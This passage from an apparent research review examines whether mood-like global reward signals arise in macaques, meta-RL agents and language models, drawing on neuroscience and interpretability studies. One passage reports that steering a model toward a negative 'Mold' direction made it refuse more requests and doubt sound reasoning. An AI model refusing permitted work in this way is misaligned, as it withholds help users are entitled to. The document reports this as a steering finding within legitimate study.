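The closest animal analogue of a general favourability signal comes from four macaques in *Global reward state affects learning and activity in raphe nucleus* (Wittmann, Fouragnan and colleagues, 2020). Each session of 200 trials used three new pictures, and the monkeys chose between two of them on each trial. Each choice produced either a drop of juice or nothing. Because the pairs kept changing, the researchers could separate each picture's own reward history from the monkey's recent rewards in general, which they call the global reward state.

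They then predicted whether a monkey would choose the same picture again the next time it appeared. Rewards from that picture, a habit of choosing it, and recent rewards from any source all made this more likely. A monkey was more likely to stay with a picture after a win if the global reward state was high, and more likely to abandon it after a loss if the state was low.

Wittmann and colleagues captured this by adding a running average of recent rewards, $\bar R$, to the prediction error:

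$$\delta = (r - Q) + w_R\,\bar R$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the chosen picture and $w_R$ is a weight that the researchers fitted to the monkeys' choices. Suppose $Q$ is 0.5 and $w_R$ is 0.2. After a loss, the error is −0.34 if the running average is 0.8 and −0.46 if it is 0.2, so a loss produces a smaller error when the running average is high. After a win, the errors are +0.66 and +0.54 respectively. The model with this term fitted better than the next-best model in 47 of 65 sessions. The probability that the weight was positive was 83%, 87% and 95% in the three experiments. This is moderate support for the model, although the effect on the monkeys' choices is clear without the model.

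The running average also predicted how quickly the monkeys responded, better than any other variable the researchers tried, while the values of the two pictures on offer had no significant effect on speed. A higher running average therefore went with both faster responses and a more generous view of each outcome, much as Eldar and colleagues would expect of a good mood. However, the average measures recent earnings, not surprise, so it fits the average-reward theory of mood better than the momentum theory. It would also rise when a monkey chose well in an unchanged environment, so it does not measure richness alone.

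Brain scans from 25 of the sessions linked the running average to activity in the anterior insula, next to the orbitofrontal cortex, and in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small brainstem structure that supplies the cortex with serotonin. The signal appeared in the insula after both wins and losses, but in the dorsal raphe only after losses. Insula activity first followed the past average and, a few seconds later, the new outcome. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not show this signal, and its activity reflected the comparison between the two pictures instead.

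If that division holds, a network that models prefrontal choice should represent comparisons, and a general favourability signal may reach it from elsewhere. But the boundary between the areas is uncertain across species. Wittmann and colleagues point to links between the macaque insula and the rodent orbitofrontal cortex, which may explain why Jeong and colleagues found reward-rate signals in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex.

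Scans show only that activity and reward are correlated, but *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025) also reports an intervention. The raphe nucleus showed distinctive activity when monkeys moved between a highly motivated state, which they were in when rewards were abundant, and a poorly motivated state, which they were in when rewards were scarce. Disrupting the nucleus made the monkeys less sensitive to how much reward was available. Of the animal findings, this is the closest to the causal test for a mood.

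The monkeys may instead be crediting rewards to the wrong picture. *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (Walton, Behrens and colleagues, 2010) reports that monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex could no longer tie a particular reward to a particular choice, and relied on a rough average of recent history. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* (Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth, 2022) describes a similar result for a more lateral area, where damage or disruption leads monkeys to repeat choices that they made when the global reward state was high. The effect in healthy monkeys could be a weaker form of the same error. Simulations by Wittmann and colleagues show that their learning rule spreads credit forward to later choices, so the two accounts make similar predictions for behaviour.

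### What the same test would show in an agent

No published study appears to have looked for this signature in an artificial meta-RL agent. The researchers' regression needs only a record of choices and rewards, which a frozen agent can produce in any quantity, so the test would be easy to run, though it is hard to know which result to expect.

Take the linked arms from the earlier example, in the noisy version where good arms pay 80% of the time and bad arms 20%. Once a player knows which world it is in, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an arm pays on the next pull:

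| World | Untried arm | Arm that has won once | Arm that has lost once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The arm that won is better than an untried one by 0.10 in the rich world and 0.19 in the poor world. The arm that lost is worse than an untried one by 0.19 in the rich world and 0.10 in the poor world. The ideal player has more reason to switch in the rich world after either outcome, because knowing that the world is rich raises its estimates most for the arms it has tried least.

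A high global reward state made the monkeys more inclined to stay with their current choice. In *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex*, it made human adolescents less inclined to stay, and this effect grew with age. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' rule may be no help in a laboratory bandit but useful in nature, where one choice often affects the next. So a well-trained agent could have a good estimate of how rich its environment is and still not behave like a monkey. An experimenter should look for an effect in either direction, and should expect none in an agent trained only on independent arms.

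Testing for the effect on speed would also require changing the agent. Standard bandit agents act once per step and cannot speed up, so the experimenter would have to let them choose how fast to work and make working slowly reduce their total reward.

Other models have a rule for average reward built in. *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour* fitted one such model to 24 rats over 24 days, with the average reward rate controlling either how fast the simulated rat learned or how much it explored. The model's success shows that such a rule can describe animal behaviour, but it is not evidence that a network would learn the rule in training.

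### Why a resemblance is weak evidence

Any system that plays the two-spout game well has to keep track of what each side is worth. Hattori and colleagues decoded the difference between the two values, their sum and the last chosen value from both mice and networks, but a short program with two running averages would contain all three. Finding these signals therefore shows only that the mice and networks solve the task, which their behaviour had already shown.

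The main parallel between mouse and network was partly built in. Hattori and colleagues updated the networks' weights only once per session so that learning within a session would have to rely on activity. The finding that mice learn in a similar way is a real discovery, but the networks had no alternative. The researchers say they did not intend the network as an accurate model of the brain, and it differed from the mice in some details. The networks learned to alternate between spouts, which is a good strategy because an uncollected drop remains available, but the mice did not. The signal for the difference between the two sides grew stronger with training in the networks but not in the mice.

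A match between a network and a brain area is also less informative when the same kind of network matches several areas. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, found that mice given repeated reversals came to infer values without relying on plasticity in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Recurrent networks went through the same shift, and the amygdala's activity resembled theirs, so this resemblance is not specific to the prefrontal cortex.

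Similar activity can have different causes, too. Sun and colleagues note that the spiral path traced by their rats' prefrontal activity resembles a pattern in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. The retrosplenial pattern comes mainly from neurons that hold reward history separately from other information, whereas the prefrontal one comes from neurons that mix value with the stage of the journey. So a brain and a network can also produce the same pattern in different ways.

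Recurrent networks also do not always outperform rival models. Wojcik (2025) found that only a network with a separate controller, which first learns to steer the network and later leaves the changes to the network's weights, reproduced the way prefrontal activity changed during learning. Jeong and colleagues found that a recurrent network that learns to predict reward failed to reproduce how quickly mice relearned a cue after different kinds of extinction training.

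The similar effects of silencing in mice and networks do little to favour meta-RL, because under almost any theory, silencing part of a system that carries reward history will weaken its use of that history. A stronger case would need a prediction that rival models do not share. For example, animals raised in slowly changing and fast-changing environments might differ in how long they hold an estimate of richness, by the same amount as networks trained on the two schedules. The animals also had thirst, fatigue and a lifetime of earlier experience, which the networks lacked, and any of these could produce a slow signal that follows reward.

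## Agents that are given a separate channel for global modulation

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin spread through large areas of the brain and change how the neurons there respond to their inputs. A plain recurrent network cannot change its overall manner of working in this way, but several groups have built agents with a channel that reaches every unit at once, which would be a natural place for a mood. In some of these agents, the designers chose the signal that the channel carries, so experiments on them can test only the effects of that signal. Evidence on whether a mood arises without being built in has to come from agents that learned the signal in training.

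### A network that adjusts another network

*Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours* (Vecoven et al., 2020) describes a meta-RL agent made of two networks. The main network chooses the actions and has no memory, because it receives only the current observation. The modulating network is recurrent and receives the rest of the agent's history, including its past actions and rewards. From this history it computes a list of numbers, $\mathbf z$, and sends it to every neuron in the main network.

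An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $x$ and passes it through a fixed activation function $\sigma$. The function here cuts off anything below −1 or above 1. In the modulated version, $\mathbf z$ sets the slope and the offset:

$$\text{output} = \sigma\big(\mathbf z^{T}(x\,\mathbf w_s + \mathbf w_b)\big) = \sigma\big((\mathbf z^{T}\mathbf w_s)\,x + \mathbf z^{T}\mathbf w_b\big)$$

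Each neuron has its own weights $\mathbf w_s$ and $\mathbf w_b$, so the same signal can affect two neurons differently. For a neuron with $\mathbf w_s = (1, -1)$ and $\mathbf w_b = (0, 0.5)$, a signal of $(1, 0)$ gives a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, so an input of 0.4 produces an output of 0.4. A signal of $(0, 1)$ gives a slope of −1 and an offset of 0.5, so the same input produces an output of 0.1, and stronger inputs produce weaker outputs.

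At each step of an episode, the modulating network updates its hidden state and computes a new $\mathbf z$, which sets the slopes and offsets of the main neurons. The main network then turns the current observation into an action. The outer loop uses an actor-critic method to train all the weights together. Once the weights are frozen, what the agent has learned about its task can affect its actions only through $\mathbf z$.

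The agent is a convenient place to look for a mood, because any information about richness that affected its choices would have to pass through $\mathbf z$. The actor and critic share no weights, and each has its own modulating network, so the actor's signal is not directly trained to predict reward. Agents with a shared hidden state are harder to interpret partly because that state is trained to predict reward.

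The channel is much wider than the word "global" suggests. In the simplest task, $\mathbf z$ has 20 numbers, and the main network's 11 neurons have 22 slopes and offsets in total. The signal can therefore adjust almost every neuron separately, so it need not act as one overall setting.

### What the signal came to encode

Vecoven and colleagues tested the design on three tasks. In the simplest, the agent has to hit a target on a line, but the position it sees is shifted by an offset between −10 and 10 that stays fixed for the episode. A hit gives 10 points, and a miss loses points equal to the distance from the target. In the second, the agent moves across a plane towards a target while wind pushes it. Each gust blows within 45 degrees of a main direction, which differs between episodes. The third has two targets, one worth 100 points and the other −50, and the agent has to find out which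 is which.

The researchers compared the modulated agents with ordinary recurrent agents that had the same number of recurrent units and within 2% as many weights. Over 15 training runs per task, the modulated agents learned faster, ended with higher rewards and varied less from run to run. On the offset task they averaged 4,534 points, compared with 4,679 for the best possible strategy. An ordinary recurrent agent did equally well on that task once the researchers removed the hidden layers after its recurrent part. The modulating channel therefore seems to make the skill easier to learn but is not necessary, at least on this task.

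In the offset task, $\mathbf z$ hardly depended on the offset at first. As the agent gathered evidence, $\mathbf z$ settled at a value that varied smoothly with the offset, then held steady while the target moved. It had become an estimate of the task, although the agent was trained only on reward. This estimate could form quickly. The best strategy, which Vecoven and colleagues derive, begins by aiming about 7 units to one side of where the target appears to be. A miss of more than about 3 units then implies that the target is on the other side, so one attempt is enough to determine the offset in roughly four out of five episodes, and two attempts are enough in the rest.

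In the wind task, the agent needed more observations because each gust is only a noisy sign of the main direction. The signal came to depend only on the wind direction and not on the target's position, which the agent could already see. The agent was performing well after about 40 steps, while the signal was still settling. This is a better example of integrating over many observations than the large-drop and small-drop blocks in Hennig and colleagues' networks, where one drop was enough. However, the agent was integrating its own displacements rather than its rewards.

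With the two targets, the signal was harder to interpret. Some of its numbers depended on which target was good, some stayed constant, and some kept changing with the agent's situation. Vecoven and colleagues also held the signal $\mathbf z$ at its starting value, and the agent kept exploring as if it knew nothing. When they let the signal change, the agent learned to go to the good target. With the signal then held at its adapted value, the agent still went to the good target but was a little worse at avoiding the bad one. When they swapped the targets with the signal still held, the agent went to the wrong one every time, and it recovered once they let the signal change again.

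This tests the signal's causal role more directly than any of the hidden-state studies of bandit agents did. But the signal controlled a preference between two targets, which is the kind of specific preference that the test of breadth is meant to exclude. The tasks also allow no behaviour except moving towards something, so they can't show whether the signal affects other kinds of behaviour.

The tasks also provide almost no evidence about whether agents estimate richness, because they hardly differ in it. An agent that knows the offset earns 10 points per step whatever the offset is, changing the wind's direction leaves the plane equally rewarding, and there is always one good target and one bad one. Training filled the channel with whatever distinguished one task from another, which was never how rewarding the environment was. The theory in the earlier sections suggests that the same architecture,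 trained on the rich and poor worlds with linked arms, would put a richness estimate in $\mathbf z$, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Moods that designers specify

In most work on affect in reinforcement-learning agents, researchers attach an emotion to some feature of the learning problem, such as the agent's value forecasts, and then test whether it speeds up learning or helps people understand a robot. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers from this field, which goes back to the late 1990s, in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. They warn at the outset that the topic does not imply that agents learn their emotions.

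Chelu and Precup (2025), in *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making*, built the momentum theory of mood into an actor-critic agent. They started from policy mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in steps, keeping each new policy close to the previous one. They added momentum to these steps, so that the policy keeps moving in its recent direction. Their analysis shows that the agent then needs fewer steps to reach the best policy. In their simulations, the benefit was clearest in environments where few paths connect the states and rewards are far in the future. The benefit persisted with errors in the value forecasts up to a certain size.

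This supports the claim that a mood-like mechanism is useful, which is part of the case for expecting one to evolve. It is only distantly relevant to meta-RL agents, because the momentum was built in by the designers rather than learned by the agent. It also acts on the policy during training, so it would have no effect in an agent with frozen weights.

In *Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan describe a "computational mood" made of three global settings. One, named after dopamine, multiplies the prediction error. The other two are named after serotonin: one rewards the agent for varying its actions, and the other subtracts a penalty for being near danger. They trained agents in a maze with ghosts, modelled on Pac-Man, and in dungeon rooms with lava. Quadrupling the dopamine setting raised the average score in the maze from 134 to 155 and the share of dungeon episodes ending in death from 4.1%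 to 12.3%. High serotonin settings cut that share to 1.3% and lowered the score.

The experiments do not support the paper's claim that these settings can change a trained agent's behaviour on the spot. All three settings appear only in the equations that update the weights, and Fumarola and Ruan trained new agents for each of 36 combinations, so each mood is a different set of agents. One plot does show an agent becoming more cautious when its settings change mid-episode, but the traces are labelled illustrative. The effect of the dopamine setting is also puzzling because Fumarola and Ruan trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which should largely cancel a constant multiplier.

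In what appears to be a revised version of *Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan state the problem themselves and prove the obvious proposition: if the network that chooses actions does not read the mood, rewriting the mood cannot change its choices. The revised agent takes three mood settings as an input, which scales and shifts the activity of its hidden layers much as $\mathbf z$ does in Vecoven and colleagues' design. In each training episode, the program draws a mood at random and trains the agent to maximise

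$$\beta_R \times \text{reward} \;-\; \beta_C \times \text{harm} \;+\; \tau \times \text{randomness of its actions}$$

where $\beta_R$, $\beta_C$ and $\tau$ are the three settings. After freezing the weights, they changed only the settings, with these results in the maze:

| Mood | $\beta_R$ | $\beta_C$ | $\tau$ | Average score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 141 | 2.4% |
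| Seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 132 | 0.9% |
| Exploratory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 148 | 3.1% |

They also let the agent's own forecast of harm change its mood. When the forecast rose unusually high, the program moved the settings from seeking to cautious over ten steps. The typical distance to the nearest ghost went from 2.4 to 5.8 squares, and the chance of a collision after such a rise fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. In the dungeon, deaths after such a rise fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent lost about a tenth of the remaining reward. *Knobs of the Mind* (Ruan, Fumarola and Torres), an Amazon demonstration at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, describes the same idea on a four-legged robot.

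These agents pass the tests of breadth and causal role by design, since changing the few numbers that set an agent's mood changes how close it goes to danger, how much it earns and how varied its actions are. They fail the test of content because the mood is not an estimate of anything. The training program picks it at random, regardless of how rich the maze is.

Fumarola and Ruan's settings differ from mood in Nettle and Bateson's sense in a more basic way, because they change what the agent is trying to achieve. An animal in a bad mood wants the same things as before but has come to expect less from the world, so different behaviour suits it. An agent told that the penalty for collisions has doubled and an agent that has discovered twice as many ghosts may both keep their distance, but only the second has learned something about its environment.

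One of their side results bears on emergence, because it shows that an agent can fail to use a mood channel even when its training objective depends on mood. When they added the mood to the agent's other inputs, 3 of 12 training runs produced agents that behaved almost identically in every mood. Scaling the hidden layers reduced this to 1 run in 12, and the failure disappeared only when they added a training term that penalises the agent for treating different moods alike.

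### Learning how to respond to recent reward

Meta-gradient learning lies between a mood that a designer writes down and one that training produces. Every learning algorithm has settings that the designer normally fixes in advance, such as the learning rate or the size of the bonus for exploring. A meta-gradient method adjusts a setting $\eta$ while the agent learns. The agent updates its weights $\theta$ using the current setting, and the method then works out whether a slightly different setting would have produced a better update:

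$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta - \beta\,\frac{\partial\, L_{\text{score}}(\theta')}{\partial \eta}$$

$L_\eta$ is the loss that trains the agent, $L_{\text{score}}$ measures how well the updated agent does, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Unlike the meta-RL agents described so far, this one keeps updating its weights. Anything mood-like would show up in how the agent learns, and might leave no trace in a hidden state.

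Ordinary meta-gradients have no memory of earlier conditions. In *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments*, Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) studied a version in which a small network computes the setting from the agent's recent rewards. In one of their environments, the agent picks up one of two objects, worth +1 and −1, and the objects swap values every 100,000 steps. The agent has no memory and must relearn its policy after each swap, so it needs to explore more for a while.

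Over 10 million steps, a meta-gradient method without access to recent rewards earned about 6% more total reward than the best fixed exploration bonus. The same method earned about 40% more when it had access to recent rewards. The version without access kept the bonus almost constant, while the version with access raised it sharply after every swap.

Luketina and colleagues then examined the rule the small network had learned by giving the network five artificial reward histories: high, low, zero, rising and falling. In the two-object world, the rule set exploration highest when rewards were low and lowest when they were rising. The researchers ran the same test on a second kind of agent, whose environment switched among 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. For these agents, the rule set exploration highest when rewards were low or zero and lowest when they were high. The rising, falling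 and zero histories have the same average, but the network responded to them differently.

This difference between trained agents resembles, on a small scale, the dispute between theories of mood. In one environment the best sign that things were going well was a rising reward, as in the momentum theory, and in the other it was a high reward, as in the average-reward theory. The two cases also used different learning algorithms, so the environment may not fully explain the difference. Still, what a mood should measure may depend on how the environment changes, in which case neither theory has to be right for every animal.

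The result falls short of a mood in other respects. Luketina and colleagues chose both the input and the setting it would control, so training determined only how the input affected the setting. For the two-object agent, the input covers the last ten batches of experience, about 160 steps, which is brief next to the 100,000 steps between swaps. The two-object world is also always equally rich, so low reward means that the agent's policy is out of date, and the sensible response is to explore. In a world that had become poor, exploring more might be a waste.

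### A project designed to find a learned mood

*Mood-Inspired Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments with Temporal Autocorrelation*, by Streicher and Dayan, describes the project closest to this question. They study bandits in which a hidden, gradually changing factor raises or lowers the quality of every option. As a benchmark, they compute the best possible behaviour for a player who knows how the factor changes. They then apply meta-gradient learning to an agent without that knowledge. The agent would learn both which options to choose and a subjective reward function, which determines how much each outcome counts for its learning. They suggest that mood in people may be part of such a function, since it affects how rewarding an outcome seems.

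A small calculation shows how a learned reward function could come to resemble mood. Suppose the hidden factor has just risen, so that each of four options gives 2 points more than the agent expects. The agent tries each option once and moves its estimate for that option halfway towards the reward it perceives. In the version with a mood, the perceived reward is the real reward plus the current mood. The mood is the momentum of Eldar and colleagues with $\eta = 0.5$, and it starts at zero.

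| Option tried | Mood at that moment | Rise in estimate without mood | Rise in estimate with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.88 |

By the fourth option, the agent with a mood has learned nearly all of the 2-point rise in a single visit. But if the factor has now stopped rising, the agent's good mood will push its estimate for option 1 about 0.4 points too high on the next visit. And if only option 1 had improved, the mood would have wrongly raised the estimate for option 2 by half a point. The right strength for the mood depends on how closely the options move together and how long the changes last, and a meta-gradient method could learn it from experience. If the options are unrelated, the method should learn to set the strength to zero.

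Streicher and Dayan report that the method improved exploration in a bandit that does not change, and describe baselines for the new problem. They do not report what reward function the agent learned, and no paper or preprint with results appears to have followed as of December 2026.

If the agent learned a mood-like reward function, this would be good evidence that optimisation produces mood in such a world when the learner has a separate channel for it. It would be less direct evidence about an agent with frozen weights. Distorting rewards helps the agent in the table because it learns about each option separately and slowly. A player that knew the options moved together could raise all four estimates after a single surprise, with no distortion. A recurrent meta-RL agent that had learned to infer the hidden factor would be more like that player. It could accurately estimate how favourable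 its environment is and apply that estimate to every option, without ever treating an outcome as better than it was.

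## Evidence from large language models trained by reinforcement learning

Like other meta-reinforcement-learning agents, large language models learn from reward on many tasks and then adapt to new ones without further changes to their weights. Two papers from 2026 describe a signal inside these models for how well things are going, and show that changing it alters several unrelated behaviours. No experiment on agents trained on bandit or foraging tasks has shown such a wide effect. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they receive any reward, so reinforcement learning may contribute little to the signal.

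### How a language model resembles a meta-RL agent

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts maths problems, programming tasks and much else, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training corresponds to the outer loop, and a conversation corresponds to the inner loop. During a conversation the weights stay fixed, but the model can pick up a user's preferences or learn from an error message.

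*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studies one such model using a game that closely resembles a bandit task. The model must rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden rule, such as containing a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. It then gets a new paragraph with the same rule. Once it has found the rule, it can succeed on the first attempt every time, much as a bandit player settles on the machine that pays.

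Language models differ from the bandit agents mainly in that they learn from text before reinforcement learning, whereas the bandit agents started from random weights. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model probably needs to represent people's emotional states to predict text well.

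Reinforcement learning seems to build on patterns already present in the pretrained model. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, left the weights of four pretrained models unchanged and trained only a fixed vector to add to the activity at each layer. On maths problems, this matched and sometimes exceeded the accuracy of full training, which suggests that full training had mostly strengthened existing patterns. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They took a direction from the activity of a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, and adding it to the activity of a reasoning model derived from Llama caused backtracking. So a mood-like variable in a language model could have formed before reinforcement learning.

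Language models also handle memory differently. They are transformers, so they can recompute an estimate of their environment from earlier tokens whenever it is useful. They could therefore behave as if they had a lasting mood without any lasting internal activity.

### A maze of neutral symbols

In ordinary training tasks, reward is hard to separate from meaning, since code that earns no reward is usually also bad code. To study reward without such associations, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, built a grid maze in which every square holds one of three emoji chosen to be neither pleasant nor unpleasant: a card index, a set square and a receipt. The researchers call them Mold, Gold and Path, but the model never saw these names. Gold gives a reward of +20, Mold −10 and each Path square −0.1, according to *functional-wellbeing*, davidafrica's collection of models from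 an independent replication.

At each step, the model received a line of text giving its position and the symbols in the four neighbouring squares, and it replied with a letter for the direction to move. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. After reinforcement learning had made it good at the maze, the researchers recorded its activity as it chose the last move of each run. They then calculated two directions:

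$$v_{\text{Gold}} = \bar h_{\text{Gold}} - \bar h_{\text{other runs}}, \qquad v_{\text{Mold}} = \bar h_{\text{Mold}} - \bar h_{\text{other runs}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{Gold}}$ is the average activity in runs that ended on Gold, and $\bar h_{\text{Mold}}$ is the average in runs that ended on Mold. The two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.85. (A cosine of −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated.)

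The method produces part of this opposition, because each direction subtracts an average that includes the other kind of run. If the averages for Gold, Mold and Path were equally far from one another, the cosine would already be −0.5. The researchers also measured Gold and Mold against Path runs alone, where equal distances would give +0.5, and the two directions still pointed opposite ways. The method therefore doesn't explain all of the opposition, but the replication's figure of −0.54 for the same small model is weaker evidence than it looks because it is close to −0.5.

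The researchers then steered the model with these directions on tasks unrelated to the maze. Pushing towards Mold had four effects:

- The model became less confident. After answering a factual question, it gave a lower probability to the statement that its answer was correct.
- It refused more requests.
- It backtracked to the point of getting stuck, interrupting sound reasoning again and again to doubt it.
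- It answered questions about its own state, or about the emoji, in more negative language.

Pushing towards Gold had the opposite effects. Outside the maze, the model's activity also lay further towards Gold when it answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly than when it got them wrong. Han and colleagues call the axis one of functional welfare, meaning an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

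The effects persisted across many controls, including swapping which emoji earned reward, changing the model's size and family, using a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and starting from a model without instruction training. They also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so reward was not essential.

In the most important control, adding the trained model's directions to a copy that had never seen the maze changed its behaviour in the same ways. The effects also appeared in models with pretraining only. Han and colleagues conclude that maze training recruited an axis that already existed. The replication fits this account. In a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two directions went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 later, while in a Llama-3.1-8B model that failed to master the maze, it stayed near zero.

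This evidence is mixed on whether reward training produces a mood on its own. Training in a small maze of arbitrary symbols was enough to connect reward to a variable that affects the model's confidence, persistence and tone, even though nobody rewarded the model for making that connection. But the variable came from learning to predict text, and an agent trained from scratch on slot machines has no similar variable to connect reward to.

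### An axis for being on the right track

Jiang and colleagues found a related axis without training the model on any rewards. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, write 300 hidden-rule games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the small model they were studying. In each game, the player finds the rule at a point the researchers picked at random. The researchers ran the text through Qwen and looked at its activity in the first paragraph after the discovery. They then subtracted the average activity on the tokens before the rule was met from the average on the tokens after. If the rule is to include a dash, for instance, this is the activity after the dash minus the activity before it.

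The value axis is the average of this difference over all the games. The researchers tested it on 25 rules they had not used to build it. In more than 95% of comparisons, a token from after the rule was met scored higher on the axis than one from before. They interpret the axis as an estimate of how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

To track Qwen's score on the axis over long stretches of reasoning, they had it attempt 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, ten times each. In 1,584 of the 4,550 attempts, the model used at least one phrase that signals backtracking, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". They averaged the score on the axis in blocks of 500 tokens. Attempts with backtracking had lower scores, and the score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The averages for late blocks should be interpreted cautiously, because only 458 of the attempts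 with backtracking and 305 of the other 2,966 reached the last block, and these were presumably on unusually hard problems.

Steering changed the model's behaviour as a change in confidence would. When steered towards high value, the model was more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed, was less likely to backtrack, and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. When steered towards low value, it expressed self-doubt, backtracked more, and wrote long programs with rambling explanations. When the researchers asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, the effect reversed, so steering was not just making the word "yes" more likely.

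Jiang and colleagues trained each of 50 copies of Qwen to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", by showing it pairs of better and worse answers. After training, the preferred word scored highest on the value axis among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. The researchers then asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word when naming things in a program. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, while using an ordinary word made little difference. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. The experiment resembles one that Eldar and colleagues describe, in which an irrelevant win or loss on a wheel of fortune changed how some people later felt about slot machines.

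So an event irrelevant to the task changed how the model approached it, as a mood would. The effect may not last, though, because the names recur throughout a program. The effect could come from each appearance of the word and stop when the word no longer appears.

Both sets of results support breadth and a causal role more strongly than any result from the recurrent agents. However, they don't show how much the models rely on these axes without intervention. Jiang and colleagues shifted the models' activations by up to half their typical size, and excluded settings at which more than half the output was unusable. Shifts that large may produce states that the model never enters by itself.

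### Emotions that follow the passage

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions more directly, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over each set of stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text.

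The resulting emotion vectors respond to the meaning of a passage, not only its wording. When a user mentions taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous shifts activation from one set of emotion vectors to another. The vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

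A mood, however, has to persist, whereas these representations reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing at that moment. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, characters in a story and the assistant, so a sad passage activates the "sad" vector whether or not anything has gone badly for the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state stored in persistent activity, but they add that the model can still keep track of such a state by attending to earlier tokens. A lasting influence is therefore possible, but the evidence for it would have to come from behaviour or from what the model computes when it makes a decision.

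The emotion vectors and the welfare axis overlap only slightly. The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differ has a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people rate the emotions. Han and colleagues found a cosine of just 0.12 between this dimension and their welfare axis, although Gold fell on the pleasant side of the dimension and Mold on the unpleasant side.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's emotion representations alter its output but do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as animal emotions do. Decision speed has no exact counterpart in a model that does the same amount of computation for each token, but the length of its reasoning before it answers is a fair substitute. The welfare axis and the value axis both change backtracking, which affects that length. In this respect, the two axes resemble a mood more than the emotion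 vectors do.

### Progress towards a goal, or mood

In philosophy, valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state such as pain, joy or a bad mood. Williams argues in *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026) that existing evidence does not show that models have even functional valence, meaning a state that plays the same role as a pleasant or unpleasant one, whether or not the model feels it. Williams accepts that researchers have found internal states that vary in degree and respond systematically to good and bad events, but thinks other explanations fit those findings equally well.

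Alternatively, the welfare axis could be a judgement of progress towards a goal. Progress and pleasantness often don't go together. A person may become more anxious as a goal gets closer, and a calm chess player can track how a game is going without feeling much about it. A nice smell is pleasant without advancing any goal. In Williams's view, expecting to succeed is at most one of many things that can trigger a pleasant state.

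Another possibility is role-play. A language model can portray a character in pain as an actor does, and it has to represent the character's pain to do so convincingly. Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself and for fictional characters, which fits this reading. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that the distinction between having emotions and representing them may not matter for understanding what the model does. Williams replies that the two accounts lead to different predictions about which situations will trigger dangerous behaviour and what would prevent it. Williams also cites other philosophers who hold that the mental states belong to the character that the model brings into being. On that view, a state could be genuine even if it changed with the character.

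The theories of mood considered here do not require that a mood feel like anything, so a model that consistently played a character whose outlook worsened in poor environments would have a mood in their sense. For these theories, the role-play objection therefore matters less than the objection about progress, because a model could judge its progress on the current task without estimating how favourable its environment is.

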